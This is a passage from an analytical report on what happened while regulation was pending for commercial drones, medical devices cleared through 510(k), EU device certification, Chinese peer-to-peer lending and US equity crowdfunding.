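Michael Huerta, who then ran the FAA, defended case-by-case approval as a way to introduce drones "incrementally" (*FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS Movie and TV Production*). That was reasonable for six film crews, but 40 other applications were already waiting on the day he spoke. By the end of March 2015, the agency had granted 69 exemptions and had 771 petitions pending (Garvey and Salerno, *FAA Eases UAS Approvals*). It granted 34 exemptions that month. At that pace, clearing the pending petitions would have taken almost two years, even with no new ones.

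The FAA responded by reducing the work each case required. Exemption holders got blanket clearance to fly almost anywhere below 200 feet, later 400, away from airports. From April, a request that resembled an earlier one could get a "summary grant," which contractors prepared from a checklist and a template. Monthly approvals rose to 314 in May, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The final count was a little over 5,500 (the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* has 5,541 entries), for uses that include wedding videos, vineyard surveys and flight schools.

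The prohibition was still formally in force, but in practice the FAA was by then running a licensing scheme with one standard set of conditions, which it had not put through a rulemaking.

The inspector general's auditors found that the FAA relied on what applicants wrote and did not verify, before or after approval, that they met or understood the conditions of their exemptions. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, inside a five-mile exclusion zone, and said he had not read his exemption properly. Many applicants filed through lawyers, and for them the FAA had only the lawyer's address.

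Exemption holders had to file monthly activity reports, from which the FAA could have learned a good deal about how commercial drones behave. But the reports went to the air traffic office, which did not routinely analyze them or pass them to the inspectors. One holder reported flying at night, which its exemption prohibited, for four months before anybody acted. An inspector found out only because a complaint led him to ask for the file.

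As of April 2016, the FAA offered its inspectors only two online courses on drones, both out of date, and no classroom training. When an agency grants more permissions than its staff can oversee, applicants still have to wait and fill in forms, but the public gets little of the scrutiny that justified the wait.

### Part 107

The FAA proposed its small-drone rule in February 2015, when it had granted only a few dozen exemptions. It received more than 4,600 comments and published the final version in June 2016 as *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The rule, known as Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016, four and a half years after Congress asked for it and nine and a half years after the policy notice.

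Under Part 107 a person can fly a drone of under 55 pounds for business if it stays:

- within the pilot's sight, without binoculars
- at or below 400 feet, or within 400 feet of a structure
- at or below 100 miles per hour
- in daylight or twilight
- away from people who have no part in the operation

The pilot has to be at least 16, pass a knowledge test and clear a security check. The FAA put the cost of the license at about $150.

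Small drones need no airworthiness certificate, and the FAA never wrote a standard for how well they must be built. Instead, it limits where and how people may fly them, so that a drone that fails will probably hit nobody. Engineers can test most of these limits. NHTSA can't do the same as easily for driverless cars, because a taxi that must keep away from people would not be very useful.

FAA officials told the auditors that Part 107 was generally more permissive than the exemptions. Exemption holders had therefore spent up to two years under tighter limits than the agency later thought necessary, including a requirement to hold a pilot's license, which almost none of them needed afterward.

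By June 2026 nearly half a million people had qualified as remote pilots, according to Daleo (2026), in *The Great Drone Debate*.

### Hobby drones

Hobbyists far outnumbered the companies with exemptions, and for most of this period the FAA could only advise them. It could punish a reckless flyer afterward, but it usually couldn't find one, because a small drone doesn't show up on the FAA's radar and can take off from a backyard.

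In December 2015 the FAA tried to fix this by requiring owners to register. To move faster, it issued an interim final rule, *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, which expressly covered model aircraft. Owners of drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds had to sign up online and pay $5. About 760,000 hobbyists did so, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*.

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued over the registration rule, arguing that Congress had banned new FAA rules about model aircraft. The FAA argued that registration only enforced an existing requirement to register every aircraft, and that it served the 2012 law's aim of improving safety. On May 19, 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that registration was a new rule about model aircraft because it created new requirements, fees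 and penalties (D.C. Circuit, 2017). He took no position on whether Congress should lift the ban (Lawfare).

Within seven months, Congress restored the registration rule through a defense bill that became law in December 2017, as one of the lawyers who had fought the rule notes at Rupprecht Law. In October 2018 Congress repealed Section 336 and replaced it with conditions for recreational flying, including a safety test.

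Registration identifies an owner only if somebody recovers the drone. To identify a drone in the air, officials need Remote ID, a signal that works roughly like a license plate and gives the drone's identity and position. Congress told the FAA to work on this in a July 2016 law. More than two years later, the FAA had still not made a proposal, and Congress wrote a drone-transparency provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*. The provision would expire when the FAA proposed Remote ID standards or issued guidance on them, or in September 2023 at the latest.

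The FAA published the final Remote ID rule in January 2021. Pilots had until September 2023 to comply, and the agency then used enforcement discretion to give them until March 2024. The requirement therefore took over seven and a half years to reach pilots. During that time, the number of drones whose owners the FAA could not identify from the ground kept growing.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

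Part 107 left a second gap because it requires drones to stay in view. That works for photographing a house but makes drones much less useful for following a long pipeline or delivering a package across town. Flights beyond visual line of sight have needed case-by-case permission since 2016. Under Part 107 that means a waiver, which the FAA grants if the applicant shows that the flight can be safe. Exemptions also remained available after Part 107, under Section 44807, which succeeded Section 333.

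The FAA has also run test programs. Congress wanted one, which ran from 2017 to 2020, to produce standards that would reduce the need for waivers. Its successor, BEYOND, ended in 2025, and in August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase with eight new state, local, tribal or territorial governments (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a general rule and 16 months from the proposal's publication to finish it. The proposal was due in September 2024, but the FAA didn't publish it until August 7, 2025, which moved the deadline for the final rule from January 2026 to December 7, 2026.

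The proposed rule, Part 108, would let companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without a separate waiver for each operation. The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Under Part 107, the drone always yields to other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to the drone, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

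The argument for this is that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. But many small planes lack the equipment to do so, and their pilots can hardly give way to a drone too small to see. AOPA, the association of private aircraft owners and pilots, wants drones to be able to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. The FAA reopened comments on this question in January 2026, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions. In 2012, Congress had listed a "sense and avoid" capability among the issues to settle.

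The FAA missed Congress's December 7, 2026 deadline for the final rule, as Ryan (2026) reported the next morning in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule had been under White House review since July 10. By the deadline, the review had lasted 150 days, a month longer than such reviews usually take even with an extension. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, called on the administration to publish the rule and said that operators had built their plans around Congress's timetable. Until the rule is published, companies need waivers or exemptions, as they have for a decade.

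### What the ban prevented and what it cost

The safety case for the ban is weaker than it sounds, mostly because hobbyists could legally fly the same drones. The ban therefore left a large part of the risk in place. It depended on whether the pilot was paid, which has little to do with how dangerous a flight is. A professional film crew with insurance and a reputation to protect was probably safer than a beginner flying for fun.

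Reported drone sightings, mostly by aircraft pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. The FAA received another 1,400 in the nine months to September 2016, according to testimony by the Transportation Department's inspector general, Scovel (2017). His office analyzed 1,411 of the earlier reports and found that in 71 percent the drone was reportedly at or above 400 feet, the ceiling for authorized civilian flights. In 4 percent, a pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss. The FAA had not verified the reports, and a distant drone is easy to confuse with a bird or a balloon. The reports seldom identify the operator, so the number of commercial flights among them is unknown.

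Two known collisions involved recreational pilots who were not watching their drones. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near New York City, and in January 2025 another tore a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires. Both aircraft landed safely. These accidents support the FAA's caution about flight beyond the pilot's sight. The consequences of a collision were also poorly understood, and in 2016 the agency still did not know what would happen if a jet engine sucked in a small drone.

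The ban also did not stop unlicensed commercial flying. By April 2016 the FAA had opened 30 enforcement cases over drones and collected a total of $22,805 in penalties. Its policy was to educate first, and it had sent at least 625 letters explaining the rules. It proposed one large penalty, of $1.9 million, against an operator it accused of 47 unauthorized flights over congested airspace and heavily populated cities. Companies that ignored the ban ran little risk, so the delay mainly hurt those that obeyed it.

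Some companies tested their drones abroad. Google tested delivery drones in Australia in 2014. In March 2015 an Amazon executive told a Senate subcommittee that by the time the FAA approved one of the company's test drones, the company had moved on to newer designs, and that it was testing in other countries. Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in England in December 2016. Both companies wanted looser American rules, so their complaints are not neutral evidence, but they did fly drones abroad.

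The figures for what the delay cost come from the industry. When Part 107 came out, the government cited "industry estimates" that the rule could generate $82 billion and 100,000 jobs over ten years. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Issues Final Commercial Drone Regulations* (2016) attributes the estimate to the trade group AUVSI, which had earlier used the same forecast to claim that each year of delay cost the country more than $10 billion. The 2013 forecast assumed full integration of drones, which has still not happened, so it overstates what a rule for small drones within sight could deliver. It also put farming far ahead of every other use. Yet of the first 3,136 exemptions, 2,557 covered aerial photography and 1,969 covered real estate, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *AUVSI Releases Interactive Analysis of Commercial UAS Exemptions*. An exemption could cover several uses, and the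 conditions suited photographers, but the difference between the forecast and the exemptions is a reason to distrust the total.

The FAA itself made a better argument against the delay. In the preamble to Part 107, it expected drones to prevent deaths and injuries by replacing some risky crewed flights, such as those for inspecting towers and bridges. The agency had been considering a separate category for small drones since 2007, and in the nine years before Part 107 people kept doing many of those jobs the dangerous way. Nobody seems to have counted the accidents that drones could have prevented.

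## What happened when medical devices stayed on sale while their review was pending?

Congress applied both defaults to medical devices in a single law. From May 28, 1976, a company with a new high-risk device needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Companies that already sold high-risk devices could continue until the FDA asked them for evidence, and competitors could sell new products on the same terms if they were similar enough. Congress meant this to be temporary, but the FDA took until December 2019, 43 years later, to deal with the last of the old device types.

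### The 1976 law and its exception

Before 1976 the FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. That became hard to defend in the early 1970s, when the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, caused thousands of injuries. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes, with examples given by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Medical Devices* (2009):

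- Class I holds the lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors and reading glasses. Their makers follow general rules, for instance on manufacturing quality.
- Class II holds medium-risk devices, such as powered bone drills. Congress told the FDA to write performance standards for these.
- Class III holds the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. These need premarket approval, for which the evidence typically includes data from patients.

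A device unlike anything on the market went into Class III automatically, whatever its actual risk, until the FDA decided otherwise. The law therefore barred such devices from sale by default.

Congress could hardly require premarket approval for every Class III device at once. Hospitals depended on the pacemakers and heart valves they already had, and the FDA could not have reviewed them all in a few months. Congress therefore let makers keep selling older Class III devices until the FDA issued a regulation requiring premarket approval for that type. That exemption alone would have given existing makers the market to themselves, because only their rivals would have needed approval, so the law also admitted new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to old ones. Congress intended this route to be a "short-term expedient" while the FDA classified everything on the market, according to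 *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which then advised the US government on health.

### How 510(k) clearance works

The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling and names a predicate, an older device to which it claims equivalence. An FDA reviewer then works through these questions:

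1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, the FDA refuses clearance.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, the reviewer goes straight to question 4.
3. Do the differences raise new types of questions about safety or effectiveness? If so, the FDA refuses clearance.
4. Do the description of the device and any performance data show that the two are equivalent? If so, the company may sell it.

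Reviewers do not have to assess whether the predicate is safe, so clearance means only that the new device is judged to be as safe and effective as the predicate. Most submissions contain no data from patients. The FDA estimated that in 2005 it spent an average of $18,200 reviewing a 510(k) submission and $870,000 reviewing an application for premarket approval.

A predicate can itself have been cleared through 510(k). GAO pointed out that a device submitted in 2008 might be compared with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. Each version needs to resemble only the one before it, so small changes can add up to a very different product without anyone having tested the first device or the last. A company can also combine a feature from one predicate with a feature from another, even if the two have never been used together.

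If a company voluntarily withdraws a dangerous device, other companies can still cite it as a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept such predicates, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

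The exception for substantial equivalents soon became the usual route to market for new Class III devices. A House committee found in 1983 that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 introduced since 1976 had entered this way.

### The standards for medium-risk devices

Under the original plan, a new Class II device had to be equivalent to an older one and also meet the FDA's performance standard for its type. These standards could cover a device's construction, materials and testing.

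The FDA wrote almost none of these standards. In 1990 Congress stopped requiring them and let the agency choose from a wider set of "special controls," including guidelines, patient registries and monitoring after sale. The Institute of Medicine found that by 2011 the FDA had still not issued a performance standard or special control for the vast majority of Class II device types. It blamed the agency's slow work on standards and guidance on persistent shortages of staff, money and technical capability.

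More than 80 percent of devices cleared through 510(k) are in Class II, so this gap mattered at least as much as the better-known delay in Class III. It was like requiring a car's brakes to work as well as last year's when nobody had decided how well brakes should work.

### Four decades to review the old high-risk devices

Congress tried to end the Class III exception with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Before December 1, 1995, the FDA was to collect safety data on every remaining device type and either move it to a lower class or keep it in Class III. It then had a year to set a schedule for requiring premarket approval of the types that stayed in Class III.

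In 1994 the FDA sorted 117 outstanding device types into groups. It gave high priority to 15 that it considered an unreasonably high risk to public health and planned to propose rules for them by 1996. It set no dates for finishing them, and Congress's 1995 deadline passed with much of the work undone. As with the 2012 drone law, Congress had set no consequence for missing the deadline, and the devices stayed on sale.

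In January 2009, GAO reported that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices through 510(k) between fiscal years 2003 and 2007, covering 24 types of device. Two-thirds of the submissions were for devices that the FDA listed in its databases as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients. By October 2008 the agency had moved four of the 24 types to Class II, but companies could still get the other 20 cleared this way. FDA officials said they would deal with the issue as resources and priorities allowed, but gave no date.

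The FDA's clean-up began later that year. The agency had started in the late 1970s with more than 170 high-risk device types in 510(k), and 26 still needed a final decision, according to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*. In 2012 Congress let the agency settle each one by administrative order, which is simpler than a full rulemaking, but also required a meeting of outside experts for each type.

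The outcomes in the FDA's *515 Project Status* suggest that the long wait mattered more for some devices than others. The agency moved ten of the 26 types, including external pacemakers, entirely to a lower class, so the missing approvals for those types probably did patients little harm. It kept another ten entirely in Class III, including automated external defibrillators and metal-on-metal hips, and split the remaining six according to use or technology. The FDA thus eventually decided that at least some versions of 16 types needed the evidence Congress had wanted from the start.

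### Metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip usually has a ball that turns in a plastic-lined cup. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal. Designers hoped these hips would shed less material and dislocate less often. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced one called the Articular Surface Replacement, or ASR, in 2003. It came as a total hip replacement and as a resurfacing system, which puts a metal cap on the patient's own thighbone. Both versions used the same metal cup.

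Total hips of this kind were among the 15 high-priority device types on the FDA's 1994 list. In August 2001 an expert panel advised keeping them in Class III because too little was known to write special controls. But manufacturers could still use the 510(k) process until the FDA formally called for premarket approval.

The FDA cleared the ASR total hip on August 5, 2005. In its *510(k) Summary* (2005), DePuy Orthopaedics named three sets of predicates, two of its own and one from Wright Medical, and based its claim of equivalence on similar design, materials and intended use. It had not submitted a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, *New England Journal of Medicine*, January 2013) later traced the hip's ancestry through FDA records and found 95 devices across more than five decades. The earliest were three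 metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because the implants needed replacing much more often than other hips.

The article dates the clearance to July 2008, but that was a later submission that only added larger sizes, according to the FDA record reproduced by Innolitics, a company that maintains a database of clearances. By then, American patients had been eligible for the ASR for almost three years. The July 2008 decision looks worse because Australia's national joint registry, which tracks how long implants last, had reported high failure rates for the ASR in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*.

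DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in 2009, citing falling demand, but kept selling it elsewhere. On August 26, 2010, it recalled both versions worldwide. According to MedCity News (2010), new registry data from England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about 12 percent of the resurfacing systems and 13 percent of the total hips within five years. The rate for the total hips was more than four times the average for all hip replacements. DePuy said that earlier monitoring had shown the ASR performing in line with similar hips.

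About 93,000 patients worldwide had received the implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. At the registry's rates, around 11,000 to 12,000 of them would have needed a second operation within five years. Many had pain and tissue damage from metal particles that the joint shed as it wore down, and some had raised levels of cobalt and chromium in their blood.

Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the Australian data showed a difference after only nine months. That may be optimistic, because a trial for device approval often has a few hundred patients, too few to reliably detect a modest early difference, while a registry covers thousands.

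Better evidence comes from the other version of the ASR, a hip resurfacing system. Resurfacing systems needed premarket approval in the United States, so DePuy had to submit clinical data. In August 2009 the FDA told the company that it would not approve the product on that evidence, *The New York Times* reported in 2012. The total hip, which used the same cup, was on sale to American hospitals throughout. One case proves little about approval in general, but this one is unusually close to a direct comparison between keeping a device on sale during review and keeping it off the market until approval.

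In January 2013, the FDA proposed requiring approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and it issued the final order in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016). Makers that wanted to keep selling them had to apply by May 18, 2016. The FDA has approved none since, according to its page *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*, and nobody may legally sell them now. It has approved two resurfacing systems, both based on clinical data.

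### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, weakened muscles and tissue let the bladder, womb or bowel drop and press into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with stitches alone or reinforce the tissue with plastic mesh inserted through the vagina.

Surgeons had used mesh on hernias since the 1950s, and the FDA put surgical mesh in Class II. When makers offered it for pelvic surgery, the agency compared it with the mesh already on sale. In 1996 it cleared ProteGen, a Boston Scientific mesh for urinary incontinence. The company recalled ProteGen in 1999 after it wore through patients' tissue, but other makers kept the clearances they had obtained by comparing their mesh with ProteGen. The FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for prolapse in 2002.

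In 2017 a team led by Carl Heneghan at Oxford traced the clearances of 61 mesh devices for prolapse back to six products. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of them at the time of clearance. The first randomized trials appeared a median of five years later.

By 2010 around 75,000 American women a year were having prolapse repaired with transvaginal mesh. In October 2008, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of complications over three years, the FDA had warned surgeons about the mesh but said serious complications were rare. By July 2011 it had received another 2,874 reports from 2008 to 2010, covering both prolapse and incontinence repairs, and it no longer called serious complications rare. Its review of published studies of prolapse repair found that the mesh wore through the vaginal wall within a year in about 10 percent of women, and more than half of those women needed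 surgery to remove it. The number of women harmed is unknown, because doctors and patients report only some complications and nobody kept a register of operations.

In January 2012 the FDA ordered the makers of prolapse mesh to study its safety, and most chose to stop selling it instead. Four years later the FDA moved prolapse mesh to Class III, its highest-risk category. Makers got 30 months to apply for approval and could keep selling while the FDA reviewed their applications. Only Boston Scientific and Coloplast were still selling these products when the agency ordered them off the market on April 16, 2019. The two companies had not shown that, three years after surgery, repairs with mesh worked better than repairs without it, which the FDA considered necessary to justify the added risk.

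The ban came 17 years after the first clearance of mesh for prolapse, but only a little over three years after regulators set a deadline for applications. It covered only mesh placed through the vagina for prolapse. Surgeons still use mesh slings for incontinence, for which the evidence is much better.

### Is 510(k) a failure?

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process. In July 2011 the institute's committee concluded that the process is generally not meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness and cannot be made to do so while equivalence is the test. It advised the FDA to stop investing in the process and gather the information needed to design a replacement. The committee also told the agency to decide promptly on the remaining high-risk device types, Infection Control Today (2011) reported.

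The same committee said it did not believe there was a public health crisis over unsafe devices. It had some confidence in the older Class II devices because they had long been in use. But it found the available data on how devices perform after sale too poor to judge their safety, and it found no data that could show whether 510(k) had helped or hurt innovation.

The FDA and the industry both rejected the call to abandon the process, according to FDAnews (2011). Manufacturers' associations had told GAO that the process was rigorous and flexible because reviewers can ask for whatever evidence they need. GAO's figures partly support this, since the FDA cleared 67 percent of Class III submissions, compared with 90 percent for the lower classes. The lawyer Larry Pilot argued in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* (2011), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, that growing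 regulatory burdens were already driving device research to Europe.

The industry's favorite evidence was the low recall rate. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found that fewer than 0.5 percent of 510(k) submissions led to a Class I recall between 2005 and 2009. Class I recalls are the most serious, unlike Class I devices, which carry the lowest risk. Critics used the same recalls to argue the opposite. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen found in 2011 that 71 percent of the 113 most serious recalls in those years involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 19 percent devices with premarket approval.

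Neither figure settles the question. Far more devices enter through 510(k) than through premarket approval, so 510(k) devices should account for a large share of recalls. Approved devices are also riskier to begin with, so their recall rate is a poor comparison. Hall's measure leaves out the ASR because the FDA put that recall in Class II, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS), even though thousands of patients needed another operation. It also leaves out most prolapse mesh, which companies stopped selling without a recall. Because Hall's measure misses both of the best-known failures of the period, it is weak evidence that failures were rare.

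### Lawsuits as a backstop

Patients hurt by a device can sue its maker, but whether they can win has depended on how the device reached the market. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Device makers argued that a jury's verdict against a design counted as such a requirement.

*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker lead that had reached the market through 510(k) review. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed the lead. The Supreme Court let her sue. FDA reviewers had compared the lead with older ones but had not required any particular design, so a verdict for her would not contradict any specific federal requirement. The Court also noted that an average 510(k) review took about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

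*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and its maker had to build it almost exactly as approved. The Court held, eight to one, that state law could not require a different design, which blocked most of the claims.

Under the two rulings, the FDA's judgment stands if it has examined a device closely, and otherwise a jury can decide later. This is a fairly sensible division of responsibility. It is why patients with an ASR could sue, and DePuy settled for more than $4 billion, according to AAOS. More than 100,000 women brought cases over pelvic mesh.

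As a substitute for review, though, lawsuits came too late for the first patients, and the money could not undo an operation. They also depend on the maker being able to pay. A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield, filed for bankruptcy in 1985 because of the claims against it. In theory, the prospect of immunity could have encouraged makers to seek approval voluntarily, but it evidently wasn't enough for metal-on-metal total hips, since no maker has ever obtained approval for one.

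### Europe's attempt to set a date

The ASR reached European patients first. In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies check and certify riskier devices, and national authorities supervise these companies. EU legislators concluded from the hip failures, and from a French company's use of industrial silicone in breast implants, that the checks were too weak.

The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, required stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies. Devices already on the market also needed new certificates under the stricter rules, and their old certificates would expire by May 2024 at the latest.

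The notified bodies also had to qualify again before they could certify anything under the new law. The first did so in January 2019, 16 months before the rules were due to apply. In April 2020 legislators postponed the start to May 26, 2021, because of the pandemic. By that day about 20 bodies had qualified, fewer than half the number that had worked under the old rules. The first harmonised standards for the regulation followed two months later.

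By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were still due to expire. Doctors warned of shortages, particularly of specialized products for small groups of patients, because some manufacturers planned to drop those products rather than pay to recertify them.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. Makers got the extra time only if their devices posed no unacceptable risk and they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and had a contract with a notified body by September 2024. The EU was backing down, but the extension also corrected part of the original mistake, because a company could now meet its own deadline by applying and signing a contract, instead of depending on how fast reviews were completed.

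The EU's fixed date forced manufacturers to start work, unlike the American deadline of 1995, which bound only the FDA. But there were too few certifying bodies to handle the applications in time, so legislators had to postpone the date. If the current dates hold, the transition will have taken almost 12 years, and for most of that time patients will have had devices certified under the rules that allowed the ASR onto the market.

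## What happened in online lending, crowdfunding and stablecoins while rules were pending?

While rules were pending, some governments allowed the new financial activity and others prohibited it. China let people open online lending platforms for nine years before it wrote rules for them. The United States passed a law allowing the sale of shares to the public through crowdfunding websites, but the sales stayed unlawful for four years, until the rules took effect. Britain and the EU let existing firms keep trading while regulators reviewed them. The US Congress gave its law on stablecoins a fixed starting date.

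### Peer-to-peer lending in China

In peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, a website matches savers with people or small businesses that want a loan. The website charges a fee, and the saver bears the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. A platform that does only this is very unlikely to suffer a run, because the savers have agreed to wait until the loans are due.

China's first peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platform, Paipaidai, opened in Shanghai in 2007. Platforms needed no lending license. The government had a reason to leave them alone, since banks preferred large state-owned companies and small businesses relied heavily on informal loans. The market took off in 2011 with official encouragement, according to *Fintech Focus* (2018), from the Chinese financial news organization Caixin. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese platforms handled more lending than the rest of the world combined, according to the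 Hong Kong research institute HKUST IEMS.

Caixin (2021) reported that the number of functioning platforms peaked at more than 3,600 in November 2015. China's banking regulator later gave a figure of about 5,000, which may include platforms that had stopped doing business.

No rule specified what a platform could do with the money, and many platforms stopped just matching savers with borrowers. They collected savers' cash themselves, promised to repay it even if borrowers defaulted, and funded long loans with short-term deposits. This made them, in effect, banks without capital requirements, deposit insurance or a supervisor. Suppose a platform makes a one-year loan with money that savers can take back after a month. It has to persuade savers to renew, or find new ones, 11 times before the borrower repays. If savers lose confidence in the fifth month, the platform cannot pay them, even if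 the loan is good.

This model was also easy to fake, because a saver who got paid on time could not tell whether the money came from a borrower or from the next saver. Ezubao, which opened in 2014 and advertised on state television, was the best-known case. Police said in early 2016 that it had taken about 50 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) from around 900,000 people, and a former manager told state media that 95 percent of its investment projects were fake. The authorities arrested 21 people (Toh 2016, *Here Are Some of China's New Rules on P2P Lending*). In September 2017 a Beijing court sentenced the founder, Ding Ning, to life in prison. The court put the number of investors at more than 1.15 million and the sum still unpaid at 38 billion yuan.

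Fraud and unlicensed deposit-taking were already crimes in China, so Ezubao was never lawful. But nobody was responsible for examining a platform's books before it failed, and no rule required platforms to keep savers' money in a bank account that the platform's managers could not empty.

### The 2016 rules and the local offices

In July 2015 ten government bodies, led by the central bank, issued guidelines that made the banking regulator responsible for P2P lending. The regulator and three ministries published the Interim Measures, the first binding rules for the industry, on August 24, 2016. Under them a platform had to:

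- stop pooling savers' money and guaranteeing repayment
- keep customers' money with a commercial bank
- limit what one person could borrow through it to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and one company to 1 million yuan
- register with the local financial office

Existing platforms had 12 months to comply. Under the measures, the national banking regulator wrote the rules and supervised how platforms behaved, while provincial governments, through their local financial offices, registered platforms and dealt with those that failed.

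The local offices were poorly suited to the job. Their few staff had mostly worked on attracting financial firms and coordinating with banks, and had little experience of examining loans. A platform could also take savings from all over the country, so an office in Hangzhou might be responsible for the money of people in Harbin.

The local offices' incentives made things worse, because closing a platform could send angry savers to the local government, and registering one could make officials look responsible if it later failed. Under the Interim Measures, registration was not an endorsement of a platform's soundness, but savers could easily mistake it for one. Regulators told the local offices to finish registering platforms by June 2018, but the offices missed that deadline, and no platform ever completed the process.

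### What the late rules did to good and bad platforms

The rules seemed to work at first. CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people, reports that the number of platforms fell from more than 3,000 in 2015 to 2,448 in 2016, while total lending held up. A good late rule should have roughly this effect, with the weakest firms leaving and their customers moving to stronger ones.

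The stalled registration undid much of this. Savers still had no official list that separated sound platforms from fraudulent ones. In June 2018 Guo Shuqing, the head of the banking regulator, warned the public that anyone promised a return above 10 percent should be ready to lose everything. Many platforms failed that summer, and savers pulled money out of both good and bad ones. Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reported that the number of borrowers and the amount of loans had by then fallen for 28 months in a row, so the decline began around July 2018.

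Honest platforms had few ways to protect themselves. Many had also promised to cover losses, because savers would otherwise have gone to a competitor that did. When regulators banned the promise, savers had to judge the loans themselves for the first time.

Regulators then gave up on registration and pressed most platforms to close, including some that were operating normally. In November 2019 they offered platforms a way to become small-loan companies, which lend their own capital. Most of the strongest firms had already found an alternative. Lufax, backed by the insurer Ping An, and Paipaidai survived as lending businesses by arranging loans funded by banks and other institutions instead of the small savers they had started with.

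China Banking News reported that 29 P2P platforms remained at the end of June 2020, 15 at the end of August, six in mid-October and three at the start of November. By mid-November there were none, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

Guo said in August 2020 that platforms still owed savers more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion). Caixin reported that the police had recovered about 80 billion yuan, roughly a tenth of that sum, by early 2021.

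Rules led to a different outcome in the United States. In 2008, about two years after the first large American platform opened, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that the loans platforms sold to savers were securities under existing law. The two leading platforms, Prosper and LendingClub, stopped taking new money from savers for months while they registered with the SEC, and both survived. At its peak the Chinese market was ten times larger than the American one, according to HKUST IEMS. The SEC had only a handful of platforms to deal with, while Chinese officials had thousands by August 2016. Many of the Chinese platforms were already unable to repay savers without new money coming in, so enforcing the rules also meant exposing losses that had already happened.

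### Crowdfunding in the United States

American companies that sell shares to the public must normally register the sale with the SEC, which costs far more than most start-ups can afford. The JOBS Act, signed on April 5, 2012, exempted small share sales made through websites. It let a company raise up to $1 million a year this way and capped how much each person could invest.

Congress directed the SEC to issue rules permitting crowdfunded share sales (SEC, 2019) and gave it 270 days, until December 31, 2012. Within weeks of the law's signing, the SEC warned companies that any crowdfunded share sale before the rules took effect would be unlawful.

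The SEC proposed crowdfunding rules in October 2013 and adopted them on October 30, 2015, according to *A Snapshot of the SEC’s Summer 2019 Regulation Crowdfunding Report* (Zimmerman, 2019). They took effect on May 16, 2016, more than three years after the deadline. As with drones, Congress had set no backstop date.

The extra time improved the rules in at least one respect. The 2012 law called for audited accounts from companies raising more than $500,000, and the SEC's proposal repeated this. Many commenters objected that an audit could cost a large part of the money raised. The final rule let first-time issuers submit accounts reviewed by an accountant instead, which is a cheaper and less thorough check.

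### What companies and states did while they waited

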